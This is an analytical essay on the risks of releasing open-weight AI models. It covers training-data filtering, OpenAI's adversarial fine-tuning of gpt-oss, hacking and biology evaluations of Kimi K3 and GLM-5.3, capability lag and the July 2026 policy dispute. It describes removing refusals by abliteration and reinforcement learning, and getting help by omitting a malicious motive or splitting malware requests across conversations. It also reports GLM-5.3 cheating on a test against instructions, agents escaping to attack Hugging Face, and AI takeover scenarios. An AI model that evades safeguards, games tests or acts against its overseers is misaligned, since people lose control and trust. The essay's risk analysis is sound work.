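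Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data may matter less over time, because people can improve the model's reasoning after release, as they did with Alibaba's Qwen model. But training in reasoning alone can't supply facts that were left out of the data.

### Where the entanglement premise fails

For virology the premise looks false, at least in small models. A developer can leave the subject out and lose almost nothing elsewhere. Filtering also weakens the removal premise, since it takes far more effort to undo than refusal training because an attacker has to rebuild the knowledge rather than unlock it. The filtered model is less useful to virologists, but they could use a closed model instead. The trend in the GRAM experiments suggests that these results will carry over to larger models, but the largest model in either set of experiments had only a few billion weights.

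For hacking, the premise looks mostly true so far, though the evidence is one company's test of a partial filter. A better experiment would be to train a large model with security material filtered out from the start, let experts fine-tune it, and see whether it could write working attacks. If it couldn't, and was still a good programmer, the premise would be false for hacking as well. Moonshot's experience makes that outcome unlikely, because the skill emerged with ordinary programming when nobody was trying to teach it. So the Hindustan Times proposal for a leading American open model "with the dangerous capabilities stripped out" is fairly realistic for biology but not yet for cyberattacks.

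Even a very good filter affects only the model it is applied to. Moonshot published the weights of the original Kimi K3 in July, before it applied this filter, and copies are still in circulation. An attacker who finds that K3.1 Pro lacks some piece of security knowledge can ask an unfiltered model and paste the answer into K3.1 Pro's prompt.

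## What a released model adds to existing danger

Attackers can combine a new model with older models, search engines and textbooks, so a developer can't judge a release by looking at the new model alone. It has to estimate marginal risk, and the estimate depends heavily on which alternatives it counts.

In the earlier invented example, a release added 2,000 expected deaths a year because it raised attackers' chance of success from 1% to 3%. The 1% could be the chance for someone with only a search engine. If the best open model already in circulation gives attackers a 2.5% chance, the release adds 500 expected deaths a year. If attackers can already get a 3% chance by tricking a closed model into helping them, the release adds none.

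### Choosing the baseline

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A government deciding whether companies may publish dangerous models at all should exclude existing open models from its baseline, because they are part of what it is deciding about. A single company can't take back what its rivals have published, so it can fairly compare its model with the best existing open one. The government and the company could therefore both assess the same model correctly and still disagree about whether publishing it is dangerous.

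Closed models are the hardest baseline to measure, because an attacker gets only as much help from them as their safeguards let through. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a general method of getting past the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, although such methods were becoming harder to find. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on closed Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and more elaborate techniques might have worked on both. Still, anyone who has the weights can remove GLM-5.3's refusals altogether, so the true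 gap may be wider than the tests showed.

The danger closed models already pose can also fall after an open model is released. If attackers rely on a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, an equally capable open model adds no danger until the closed model's developer fixes the weakness. After that, the open model adds a great deal, and its developer can't withdraw it.

Using open models as the baseline is a problem because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases can each add little enough danger to pass the test while the total danger triples. One reckless release raises the baseline faster. Once a company has published a very dangerous model, the developer of any equally strong model can truthfully say that it adds no danger. Moonshot's policy of keeping Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models at hacking has a similar weakness. Closed models improve every few weeks,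 so the level of danger that Moonshot allows itself rises too.

A developer can avoid this by comparing every release with the open models that were available on one fixed date. It can also limit a model's total danger, whatever its rivals have published.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model against a fixed limit and measured what its release would add to existing open models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level of ability it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

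To find out, OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability.

They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking. For biology, they let the model browse the web and trained it on public and private datasets, including laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a program to find a hidden code.

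*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that, in biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and lost on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open model R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

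The hacking results were weaker. Retraining barely improved the model, which never scored above o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up on promising ideas, which have little to do with security. This suggests that models would get better at hacking as they got better at carrying out tasks in general, which is roughly what Moonshot later saw in Kimi.

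OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company published it. The researchers thought the release might slightly increase the biological ability already available from open models.

The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so it doesn't undermine the decision to publish. The choice of closed baseline is easier to criticise. The researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. No outsider had that model, so the comparison may have understated what publishing gpt-oss would add. They also didn't compare gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI was already treating as High in biology. That comparison would have shown more directly how close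 gpt-oss was to the limit.

The attack may also have been weaker than what a real attacker could manage. The researchers say that their training data was small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. But the filtering removed only about half of several biology datasets, and the model did about as well in biology as a similar closed model trained on the full amount.

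The study is nonetheless a good example for other developers, because it tested the altered model that an attacker would use and set a limit in advance. Its main weakness as evidence about danger is that no human attacker took part. The scores show what the model can answer, but they don't measure how much more someone could do in a laboratory with its help.

### From gpt-oss to GLM-5.3

The OpenAI researchers also warned that small steps can add up, and the open models of summer 2026 show how quickly this can happen in hacking.

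In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one run out of ten. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, reached step 11 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

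The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns partial credit for each stage of an attack it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on about 20 of the 41.

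GLM-5.3 came out in August and did reach it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench when Anthropic tested it, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April because of this ability, and four months later anyone could download a model that nearly matched it. The Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 results come from different testers, so the gap between those two models may be somewhat smaller or larger than it appears.

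A test by the security company Irregular gives reason to doubt some of these scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular's researchers planted weaknesses in public code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that has always been there.

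But memory can't explain all of the model's success. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown weaknesses in a browser and chained them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Irregular also tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, more than any other open model the company had tested. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

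For hacking, the danger premise looks true of at least one published model, but it is less clear how much harm will follow. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real company might have noticed the attack long before step 32. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find and fix the same weaknesses.

### What the models refuse

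An open model that refuses harmful requests adds less danger from casual misusers, since some won't bother to find or make an altered copy. Two evaluations of GLM-5.2 seem to disagree about how often it refuses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it refused most of a set of malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting past refusals.

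The explanation seems to be how the testers phrased their requests. CAISI wrote 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because so many hacking tasks are also legitimate security work. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack but stated no bad intention. Anybody who leaves out the motive can therefore get help without altering the model, though an amateur who says they want to break into a hospital probably can't.

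GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not judge whether the answers were correct. All of its results are lower bounds on what a misuser could get, because the testers only wrote prompts and did not modify the weights.

Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3's weights by abliteration, a method of removing safeguards that takes little compute. This weakened the model's refusals but left most of its ordinary abilities intact, so the method works on one of the strongest open models and not only on small ones.

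### Novices in a real laboratory

Hacking tests are fairly realistic, since real hacking also happens on computers. Biology tests are much less realistic, because in practice a person has to turn the model's advice into living cells and working viruses. The best evidence on whether AI helps people do this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026).

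The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants were given no protocols, so they had to work out the procedure themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

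The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The other results are slightly better for AI. About 69% of the people with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a reduction, to 2.62.

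That range is wide. In the invented example, if web search gives an attacker a 1% chance and the same factors applied to the whole attack, the middle estimate would mean about 400 more expected deaths a year, the bottom of the range 260 fewer, and the top 1,620 more. "No significant difference" is therefore a poor summary of the trial's evidence about danger. The researchers had planned for far higher completion rates, and they estimate that with the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

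OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss did about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, one of the models that participants in the trial could use. If test scores are any guide, an open model of that strength would have given novices modest help at most. This supports OpenAI's decision to publish, though the company made it before anyone knew the trial's result.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the open models of late 2026. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out several months after the trial ended. Better models could fix some of the participants' difficulties. In the DNA task, for instance, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Other difficulties may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is hard to convey in text what healthy cells look like or how to avoid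 contaminating them.

Skill at using AI may matter too. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model, although those who did weren't measurably more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since a determined attacker may practise with the tools for much longer than the four hours of training participants received.

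AISI's research is more worrying. Transformer reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from scratch than with the internet alone. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so the two results can both be right. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. Together, these results suggest that AI now makes planning much easier but helps less with the lab work. For mass-casualty biology, the danger premise is plausible for the strongest open models but unproven.

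### Known harm

Hackers have used open models in real attacks. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which uses Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to write commands for the Windows computers it infects. The malware then steals system information and copies documents. SC Media's *Novel Russia-linked malware taps LLM for Windows-targeted commands* reports that investigators suspect the Russian state group APT28. The Ukrainian team didn't say how well the commands worked, and competent hackers can write such commands themselves, so the model's contribution may have been small.

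TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, makes a larger claim. In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, its researchers say that groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to write advanced malware. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits weaknesses, and another used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's websites. TeamT5 says hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly powerful and easy to customise, and has few barriers to misuse.

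This is probably the best evidence of harm from open models so far, but a doubling in attacks doesn't show how much the models added. The groups might have grown for other reasons, and they also used closed American tools. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used. Some may have used DeepSeek's own online service, in which case the published weights made no difference.

The record of misuse is also lopsided, because companies can see how people misuse their closed models, but nobody can see the conversations people have with a model they download and run themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to Russian-speaking criminals and to North Korean and Chinese hackers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the Russian speakers' direct requests for malware failed,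 so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and assembled them, working on the same program across several conversations.

Researchers find misuse of open models mostly when hackers make mistakes or leave traces on a victim's machine. For example, they learned how one Chinese hacking company worked from thousands of screenshots left on a public shared drive. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe.

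None of these cases involves a biological attack, but such attacks are so rare that this is little comfort.

### Who can run the largest models

Few people have the computers or the software skills to run the strongest open models, which is one reason for calm. TeamT5 had seen no attacks using Kimi K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run.

NVIDIA lists Kimi K3's weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Holding them in memory takes eight high-end AI processors with 192 gigabytes each. A user would want more than eight, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

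Other open models are much smaller. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The table assumes eight bits per weight for these two, because CAISI found that Z.ai seems to run GLM-5.2 that way. It also assumes a rental price of $3 per processor-hour.

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Processors | Rent per hour |
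|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 8 | $24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 753 GB | 4 | $12 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8 | 320 GB | 2 | $6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, compressed further | 4 | 160 GB | 1 | $3 |

Buying eight such processors is beyond most individuals, but at this price, renting them for five hours would cost $120. Cost is therefore a barrier for someone with a laptop and no money, but hardly for a criminal gang. Cloud companies keep some record of their customers, which may deter people who fear being traced. An attacker would also need to know how to spread a model across several processors and connect it to hacking tools, which is ordinary work for a skilled engineer but probably a serious obstacle for the amateurs who most need a model's help.

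Hosting companies remove most of this difficulty by running open models for their customers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run of the institute's simulated network attack, at the developers' advertised prices, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models. An attacker who uses a host loses the privacy of running the model alone, since the host could monitor its use, though not every host will.

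Retraining a model takes much more computing than running it, which limits what people can do with the largest models. OpenAI assumed a budget of millions of dollars for its worst-case attack on gpt-oss, a model far smaller than Kimi K3. But removing a model's refusals by abliteration doesn't require a budget like that.

Smaller models further weaken the argument from cost. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Flash public information about two known weaknesses, one recently disclosed in Chrome, and the model combined the two into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Running the model for eight hours on two rented processors would cost about $48. The people involved were professionals, and an amateur might have needed far longer or failed.

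Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. The Qwen model that learned to reason from 1,000 worked solutions was trained this way. So the size of a model like Kimi K3 limits its misuse only until a smaller model can do the same things. In hacking, that took about a month. GLM-5.3, which has roughly a quarter as many weights as Kimi K3, built complete attacks on Chrome's code, which the larger model had failed to do in July.

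## The delay before open models catch up, and who benefits from it

Before GLM-5.3 was available to download, selected defenders had spent months using a closed model with similar hacking ability to find flaws in important software. One argument for open release relies on delays like this. If dangerous abilities always appear first in closed models, defenders can prepare before an open model catches up, and the no-offset premise may be false. That depends on whether the delay is long enough for them to prepare.

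### How far behind the open models are

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Researchers calculate it by taking an open model's score on a set of tests, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

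On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model, 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released two days before, was the best American open model, with a score of 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October, was also behind K3.1 Pro.

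K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had already come close to the best closed models. Moonshot announced it on July 16 and published its results on 35 tests. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A company can choose which tests it publishes, but the newsletter Interconnects reported that K3 also came third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind those two models. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

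These figures don't measure how much time defenders have. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. The wait also varies with the level of ability. Open models took 64 days to match the score that Fable 5.1 reached on September 1. They may have taken 148 days to match the lower score that Fable 5 reached on June 9, if none did so before K3.1 Pro.

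### Why the estimates disagree

Other researchers use different tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the lag since January on a broad index from their research institute, Epoch AI. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

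Three estimates cover only hacking. They come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, from AISI, and from Lyptus Research, whose work appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions to tests with private ones.

| What the tests measure | Open models | Lag in months |
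|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December | 3 |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo, in December | 6 |
| General ability | Average of the best, January to May | 4 |
| Length of tasks | The best, up to September | 4.4 |
| Hacking | Those available by April | 5.7 |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2, released in June | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, released in August | 6 to 7 |
| Various abilities, public tests | The best at the time | 4 to 6 |
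| Various abilities, private tests | The best at the time | 8 to 10 |

Open models usually lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, which is good news for defenders. But the hacking lag has shrunk since 2025, when AISI measured 6 to 10 months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests.

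Open models can also catch up faster on a single ability than the average delay suggests. GLM-5.3 trails by six or seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index, but it nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome's code after only four months.

Open models' lag is about twice as long on private tests as on public ones, probably because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. The private tests may therefore be a better measure of what open models can do on unfamiliar problems.

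Changes to the tests also affect the measured gap. In September, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on Artificial Analysis's main index. By late November it trailed by 18, with K3.1 Pro at 47 and Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The closed companies had released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed which tests it counted, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the new ones.

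Rankings based on human votes are less informative. On Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, Kimi K3 was the highest-placed Chinese model in late November, at 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). K3.1 Pro was 29th. But K3 was only 39 points behind the leader, so by the usual formula voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Fable 5.2 was only seventh, level with a Claude model from February, so these votes are a poor measure of dangerous abilities.

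The lag is also longer for people who can't run the largest models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leader, and the best that fits on one processor was 23 behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor match the best closed models within a year. An amateur with a home computer therefore gets a given capability later than a criminal gang that can rent a server.

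None of these estimates counts unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders who get a model before its release can have longer to prepare than the published lag.

Estimates differ on whether the lag will shrink or grow. Mozilla calculates that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, partly because many open developers train their models on the answers of closed ones and so need a better model to copy. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag of Chinese models might instead grow to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and developers of closed models had improved their defences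 against copying.

### Using the delay to prepare

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how the delay is supposed to help defenders. While only selected defenders had the model, they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By the time GLM-5.3 gave everyone similar abilities, some of the targets had become harder to attack.

AISI calls this interval "preparation time". For it to be sufficient, two conditions have to hold:

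- Defenders finish preparing before an open model catches up, so the time they need is shorter than the lag.
- Attackers can't get much help from the closed model in the meantime.

Suppose that defenders need 18 months to prepare for a new ability and the lag is 6 months. Attackers then have an open model with that ability for a year before the defences are ready. Because models keep improving, the defences would always be a year behind the open models. If defenders needed only 2 months, they would be ready for each new ability 4 months before open models had it.

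Defenders who can't use the closed model get less time. A hospital without access to Mythos Preview had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its software, or for an open model it could use itself. Developers of open models can also give defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights within a few weeks, so the head start was short.

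### Software flaws

Fixing a software flaw means finding it, writing a repair and getting the repair onto people's machines. AI makes the first two steps much faster. For a browser or a phone that updates itself, all three can take days or weeks, well within a lag of four to seven months before open models catch up. But power and water systems can go years without a repair, so even the longest estimated lag is too short for them.

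The last step can also create a new danger. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a repair to the code is visible before users receive it. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the repair to learn what the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 published repairs for six Firefox releases. For each release, the model built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who merely visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

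The capability lag gives no protection against this kind of attack, because the open model is already available and attackers can start work as soon as Mozilla publishes the repair. Each flaw that defenders find and fix in public gives attackers another hint. But software companies have a fairly simple remedy, which is to shorten the patch gap by delivering repairs sooner after publishing them. An attacker must also get people to visit the page, which takes some work.

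The first big test came in October. A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, noting that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little sign of damage. Then, in what people called Black October, a wave of announcements revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicion that hackers had stolen billions.

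Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stands by his view but is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive period in which companies must change how they maintain software. He sees the strain on cybersecurity teams as a sign that the system is working, because people are finding and fixing flaws. He notes that the trouble has so far been confined to organisations running large digital products.

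A wave of announced flaws is weak evidence in either direction. It may mean that defenders are ahead, because somebody can now fix those flaws, but it could equally mean that thousands of systems are waiting for repairs. Lambert doesn't show whether open models caused the thefts. The record is at least consistent with the view that the delay reduces the damage from hacking without preventing it.

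### A new virus

In biology, the delay is almost certainly too short to develop and deploy defenses. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and making and distributing enough of them took much longer. Dario Amodei estimates that the whole process would take several years at best. The longest lag in the table is 10 months, which is shorter than the time to approval alone.

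Defenders also can't start on a vaccine when a dangerous closed model appears, because they don't know which virus an attacker will choose. They can make more general preparations, such as stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and building spare vaccine factories. But governments don't need to wait for a closed model to start these projects, and a few extra months would make little difference to work that takes years.

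The published estimates also offer little evidence about biology. AISI warns that its hacking results can't support conclusions about other abilities. This uncertainty may be useful to developers, because they can change the lag in biology without changing the lag in general ability. If every open developer filtered virology out of its training data, open models could stay years behind closed ones in that subject while remaining competitive at programming. But a single developer that didn't filter could end the delay for everyone.

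### The disagreement of July 2026

The argument over who benefits from open weights escalated after Kimi K3 was released. Within a week, the White House had stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly copying American models and hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese ones, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

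On July 24, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and groups replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and @IT counted 235 signatories within days. Many signatories make money from open models, including NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but still favour publishing them. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any event, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, while a broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop better safeguards. They also worry that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

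Amodei responded for Anthropic within four days. He denied that the company had ever wanted to ban open-weight models, and said a ban would do nothing about misuse because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to that, because the most dangerous model might be one that a country trains in secret for its army.

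Unlike the signatories, he didn't think that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, with biology as his main example. He proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He wrote that this would work only if China took part, which might be possible because biological attacks threaten it too. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on industrial-scale copying of closed models, and these controls would probably lengthen the lag.

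The two sides disagree less than their argument suggested. Both reject a ban, and the letter calls for rigorous evaluation of models. Until there is enough evidence, the signatories presume that openness helps overall, while Amodei doesn't want to presume either way. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, found Anthropic's position ambiguous because it supports open models that lack dangerous abilities, while the industry expects open models to have such abilities soon.

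Testing a model before release can show whether it could help someone build a virus or break into a browser, but not whether defenders gain more than attackers. That depends on how quickly hospitals update their computers and how quickly factories can make vaccines.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights can cite one case in which a defender needed them. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its defence instead.

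The refusals are understandable, because defenders investigating an attack and attackers both need to ask how the attack code works and what it could do next. A closed model that can't tell them apart will sometimes refuse a defender who has no time to argue. Hugging Face ran an open model on its own computers, so no outside company could block it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Delangue is right that a defence can be copied easily, but a copy helps only those who install it. Hugging Face has some of the most skilled AI engineers, and few hospitals could have done the same.

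The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing weights. A company with a closed model could have arranged in advance to help known defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Attackers also use open tools. Axios reports that in August researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

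### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander thinks that governments will restrict open models in time, even if defences aren't ready. He reasons that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but demands action after the first small one, and gives the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face incident as examples. On this reasoning, campaigners should use their influence only on dangers that wouldn't be preceded by a smaller disaster.

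By that test, he thinks, AI takeover calls for action in advance, because a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thinks hacking doesn't call for advance action, because it would cause billions of dollars in damage and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism is in between, because he assumes a small attack would come before a large one.

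The weakness, he admits, is that AI may go from making attacks twice as deadly to making them a thousand times as deadly without a small attack happening in between. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

This reply depends on how quickly attacks become deadlier. Going from twice to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the deadliness of biological attacks grew at that rate, nine doublings would take more than four years, which is probably enough time for some small attacks and a political response. But the length of hacking tasks is a poor guide to the deadliness of a virus, and progress may not be smooth. If one stage of an attack stops nearly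 everyone, a single new model that solves it could make success many times more likely.

The reply about hacking is stronger, because hacking is common and Black October gave governments good reason for alarm. But that alarm may lead them to improve software repairs rather than limit open models. A government could reasonably respond to a wave of break-ins by giving defenders more AI, as the signatories of the July letter want, though this would do nothing about biological viruses.

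Alexander accepts that his approach sounds callous. He defends it on the practical ground that supporters of open weights are too strong to defeat in advance, so a campaign would use up all of safety advocates' influence and still fail. This seems a fair reading of a letter with 235 signatories, though it is a political judgement and could change quickly.

### Open models that act against people

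An open model could also act against people without anyone telling it to, which is usually called loss of control. This might happen because the developer trained the model poorly, or because somebody altered a copy and ran it without precautions.

Current models already break rules in small ways. Help Net Security reports that Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory during a test, but the model repeatedly reproduced code word for word to reach the right answers. Cheating on a test is far from resisting human control. Still, Irregular recommends that anyone using such models for hacking work check how reliably they follow restrictions before giving them more freedom, and monitor their reasoning as well as their results, which many people who download a model won't do.

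Alexander thinks the danger of takeover by open models is limited if the best closed models are trustworthy. He puts the closed models' lead at about six months. In that time they could warn people about the danger and help plan a response, and they would still be stronger when a dangerous open model appeared. He was more worried in 2016, when he assumed that anyone with an open model could become a leading AI laboratory. Training has since become so expensive that most people can use an open model but can't build a better one.

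The large companies' advantage in computing power supports his view. A copy of Kimi K3 acting on its own would have to rent or steal at least eight expensive processors to run. These companies have far more, so they could run many more copies of better systems to find and stop it. This advantage shrinks as smaller models improve, though. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, needs only one or two processors.

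The usual reply is that this is a hope rather than a plan, and several parts of it are missing:

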